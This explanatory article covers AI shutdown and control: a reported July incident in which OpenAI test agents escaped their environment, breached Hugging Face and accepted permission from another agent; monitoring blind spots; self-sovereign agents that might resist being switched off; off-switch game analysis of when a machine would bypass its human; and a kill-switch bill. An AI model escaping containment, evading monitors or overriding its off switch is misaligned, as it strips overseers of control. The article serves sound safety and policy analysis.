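OpenAI also had trouble recognising its own incident. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

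OpenAI has since added automatic alerts to its monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In that case, a 30-minute limit would have been quick enough to prevent the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against a different kind of attack.

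Anthropic's test results show how uneven monitoring can be. For its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. If every attack had an independent 50% chance of detection in each trial, only about one in 1,000 would escape all ten. Half of the 40 did, so the monitoring had consistent blind spots that running the same monitor more often would not remove.

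OpenAI eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the delay while people decide, but false alarms limit how much an automatic system should be allowed to stop. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then stops about 1,000 harmless tasks a day along with the nine dangerous ones. A company could tolerate that if each alarm ended one task that staff could restart, but not if each alarm shut down a data centre. People will therefore probably have to keep making the larger decisions, even though they are slower than an automatic system.

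### Agents that pay for their own computing

The July agents attacked other companies over the internet, but their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on machines that OpenAI could unplug. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects "self-sovereign" agents in the future, as he warns in *On the Loose*, a personal essay in Hyperdimensional. These agents would earn money, rent their own computing power and run in many places at once, so no one person could switch them off.

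The term comes from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. In Ball's summary of the paper, such an agent decides what to do, obtains its own resources, can move between computing providers and adapts to changing circumstances. He thinks the best current systems may already have these abilities. Any capable agent with a long-term goal, even one that is neither conscious nor afraid of death, may have reason to protect its computing power and money, since it would fail at the goal without them.

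These agents would still have to pay for computing power. If one copy needed eight rented chips at $3 an hour each, it would have to earn $576 a day. Ball expects that competition will push down the pay for ordinary online work and that some agents will turn to crime.

Ball proposes to control self-sovereign agents through their need for money and services. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, and most would be traceable to a responsible person. Institutions could freeze the assets of an agent that committed crimes and bar it from legitimate business. Ball opposes banning all self-sovereign agents because a ban would leave even harmless ones with no lawful way to earn money. He would also end anonymous access to large amounts of cloud computing, while protecting anonymous speech. Cloud companies and banks would, in effect, control the kill switch. The system would work only if most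 of them took part, and nobody has built it.

Ball thinks such agents will inevitably arrive, whatever governments do. One reader called it outrageous that AI company employees keep describing the danger as inevitable. Ball's argument does not rule out that objection, because he says it is deeply unclear how many of these agents there will be, and companies can affect the number by how well they guard their models' weights and how carefully they test.

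### The off-switch game

A capable machine might also interfere with its own switch. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine can achieve hardly any goal after somebody has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead, so it has a reason to keep running even without a survival instinct.

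In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the machine aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take the action it has in mind without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

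Suppose the machine gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. On average, the options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for an informed person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The machine's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option, here 6 − 0 = 6. The machine has a reason to keep the switch working because a press gives it new information.

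That reason to wait disappears if the machine is certain of its goal. If it is sure the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 10. Any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake then makes acting better by the machine's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

The incentive also depends on how well the person judges. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the action is good, and *a* the probability that the person makes the right decision in either case. Waiting is then worth

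10*pa* − 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

At *p* = 0.6 this comes to 14*a* − 8, which is above zero only if *a* is more than about 57%. The next table shows how accurate the person must be for machines with different levels of confidence:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Best option without the person | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch off (0) | 57% |
| 90% | Act at once (7) | 82% |
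| 99% | Act at once (9.7) | 98% |
| 100% | Act at once (10) | 100%, and then only a tie |

If the person is a poor judge, the machine in the first row turns itself off, which is harmless, but the machines in the other rows bypass the person. A machine that is 99% confident would override someone who is right 95% of the time, even if its confidence were unjustified.

Sometimes overriding the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also consider a more realistic adult, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability

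π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means worse judgement. At β = 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.73 − 0.4 × 20 × 0.12, or about 3.4, so the machine still defers.

For a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(C)

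Here E[π′(*U*)] is how fast, on average, the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the first term is zero and the machine gains nothing by waiting. Greater uncertainty raises σ and strengthens the incentive to wait.

Designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces a machine's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for agents with a browser, a command line and hundreds of possible next steps.

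Their model also makes the person the only source of information. Suppose the machine in the first example could find out for certain, on its own, whether the action was good. It would then act only if it was, which is also worth 6 on average, so it would no longer need the person.

A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes these assumptions, the bell curve and the formula for human error, as unrealistic in most cases. It gives conditions for deferring that hold for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

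*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) raises a more serious problem. A machine that has information the person lacks may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the person knows only that an action is worth either +10 or −20, with an average of −2. They will always press the switch, which yields 0. If the machine has information showing that the true value is +10, a perfectly helpful machine would act without permission, because acting yields 10. The person could not distinguish it from a machine that was wrong about the value. The problem grows as AI systems gain more information than the people who supervise them.

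Today's language models do not calculate these values from a stated set of beliefs, so the game describes an ideal rather than how ChatGPT works. It still helps to explain two mistakes in July. Agents acted on wrong assumptions they held with certainty about how OpenAI would grade them, and one agent that stopped to wait for permission accepted it from another agent. As the second mistake shows, a disposition to defer is safe only if the machine can also identify whom to defer to.

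### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules.

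The department could also order a company to use these powers after a "covered incident", which includes loss of control, interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records so investigators could study what went wrong.

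This would give the government a clearer power than the export rules it used against Anthropic in June, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called an awkward tool. In the same statement, the office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the June and July episodes, but the bill's text hardly supports this for July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July attack began in a test and came mostly from a model OpenAI had never released. A government lawyer could argue that agents inside another company's servers had left the test, but the unreleased model would still fall outside the bill.

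The financial thresholds also leave gaps. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, one released in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so the law could not cover it until January 2027, when a stronger model may already have replaced it. Training must also have used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ calculations on 29,000 chips for 100 days would cost about $139 million. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, training an equally capable model would then cost about $23 million, which is below the threshold. The department would have to update both definitions every year and could close these gaps when it did.

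The bill would also allow slow reporting, giving a company 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were loose again, and the 15 days would have started only then. The bill would be stronger if it covered models in internal use, counted any harm outside the test environment, and required immediate warning of ongoing incidents.

The "AI Kill Switch" bill offers little against open-weight models. Its definition of a covered company refers to access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, which may not include downloading a model's weights. Lieu's argument for passing the bill this year concerned "advanced closed-weight models", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

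The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Rep. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Not all of the bill's supporters want to slow AI development. In the sponsors' statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compares such controls to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects companies with these controls to release products sooner. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a step in the right direction but said more work is needed to address the risk of human extinction.

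### Designing for safety from the start

The Stanford panelists' proposals included what HAI calls "safety-first system design". Before a system is running, a developer who follows this approach tries to make dangerous behaviour unlikely and to limit the damage if it happens anyway.

After July, for example, OpenAI began putting agents in more isolated test environments and designing its networks so that a single breach does not open a way to the internet. It also rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible and trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing.

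Good design reduces the number of incidents, while a switch with good detection makes each one shorter. Suppose a company's agents start 100 attacks a year, each causing $1 million of damage a day until someone stops it. The yearly damage would be:

| Time until the company stops an attack | 100 attacks a year | One attack a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $1.1 billion | $11 million |
| One day | $100 million | $1 million |

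In this example, reducing attacks a hundredfold prevents more harm than responding faster, and doing both prevents the most. OpenAI's usual product safeguards achieved a reduction of about that size in one test. Design also has an advantage when most of the harm comes at the start. If agents publish private medical records in the first minute, stopping them in the second minute does not make the records private again.

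Design can also fail. OpenAI's agents escaped in July from an environment the company had tested, so a separate way to stop them is worth having. If the design fails in 1% of cases and the switch in 10%, both fail in only 0.1%, as long as the failures are independent. They may not be, because a model that hides a dangerous goal from its developers during training may also hide it from the monitor, and then nobody presses the switch. The switch is more reliable if its alarms also use evidence that does not depend on what the model writes about itself, such as network traffic.

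The people who hold the switch must also be willing to use it. The June order named only two new models, so Anthropic's customers could go back to older ones. A hospital or power grid that depended on a single AI system might have nothing to go back to, and officials would hesitate to shut that system down even in an emergency. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider requiring companies to be able to move such operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Operators would have to build that backup and practise using it before a shutdown.
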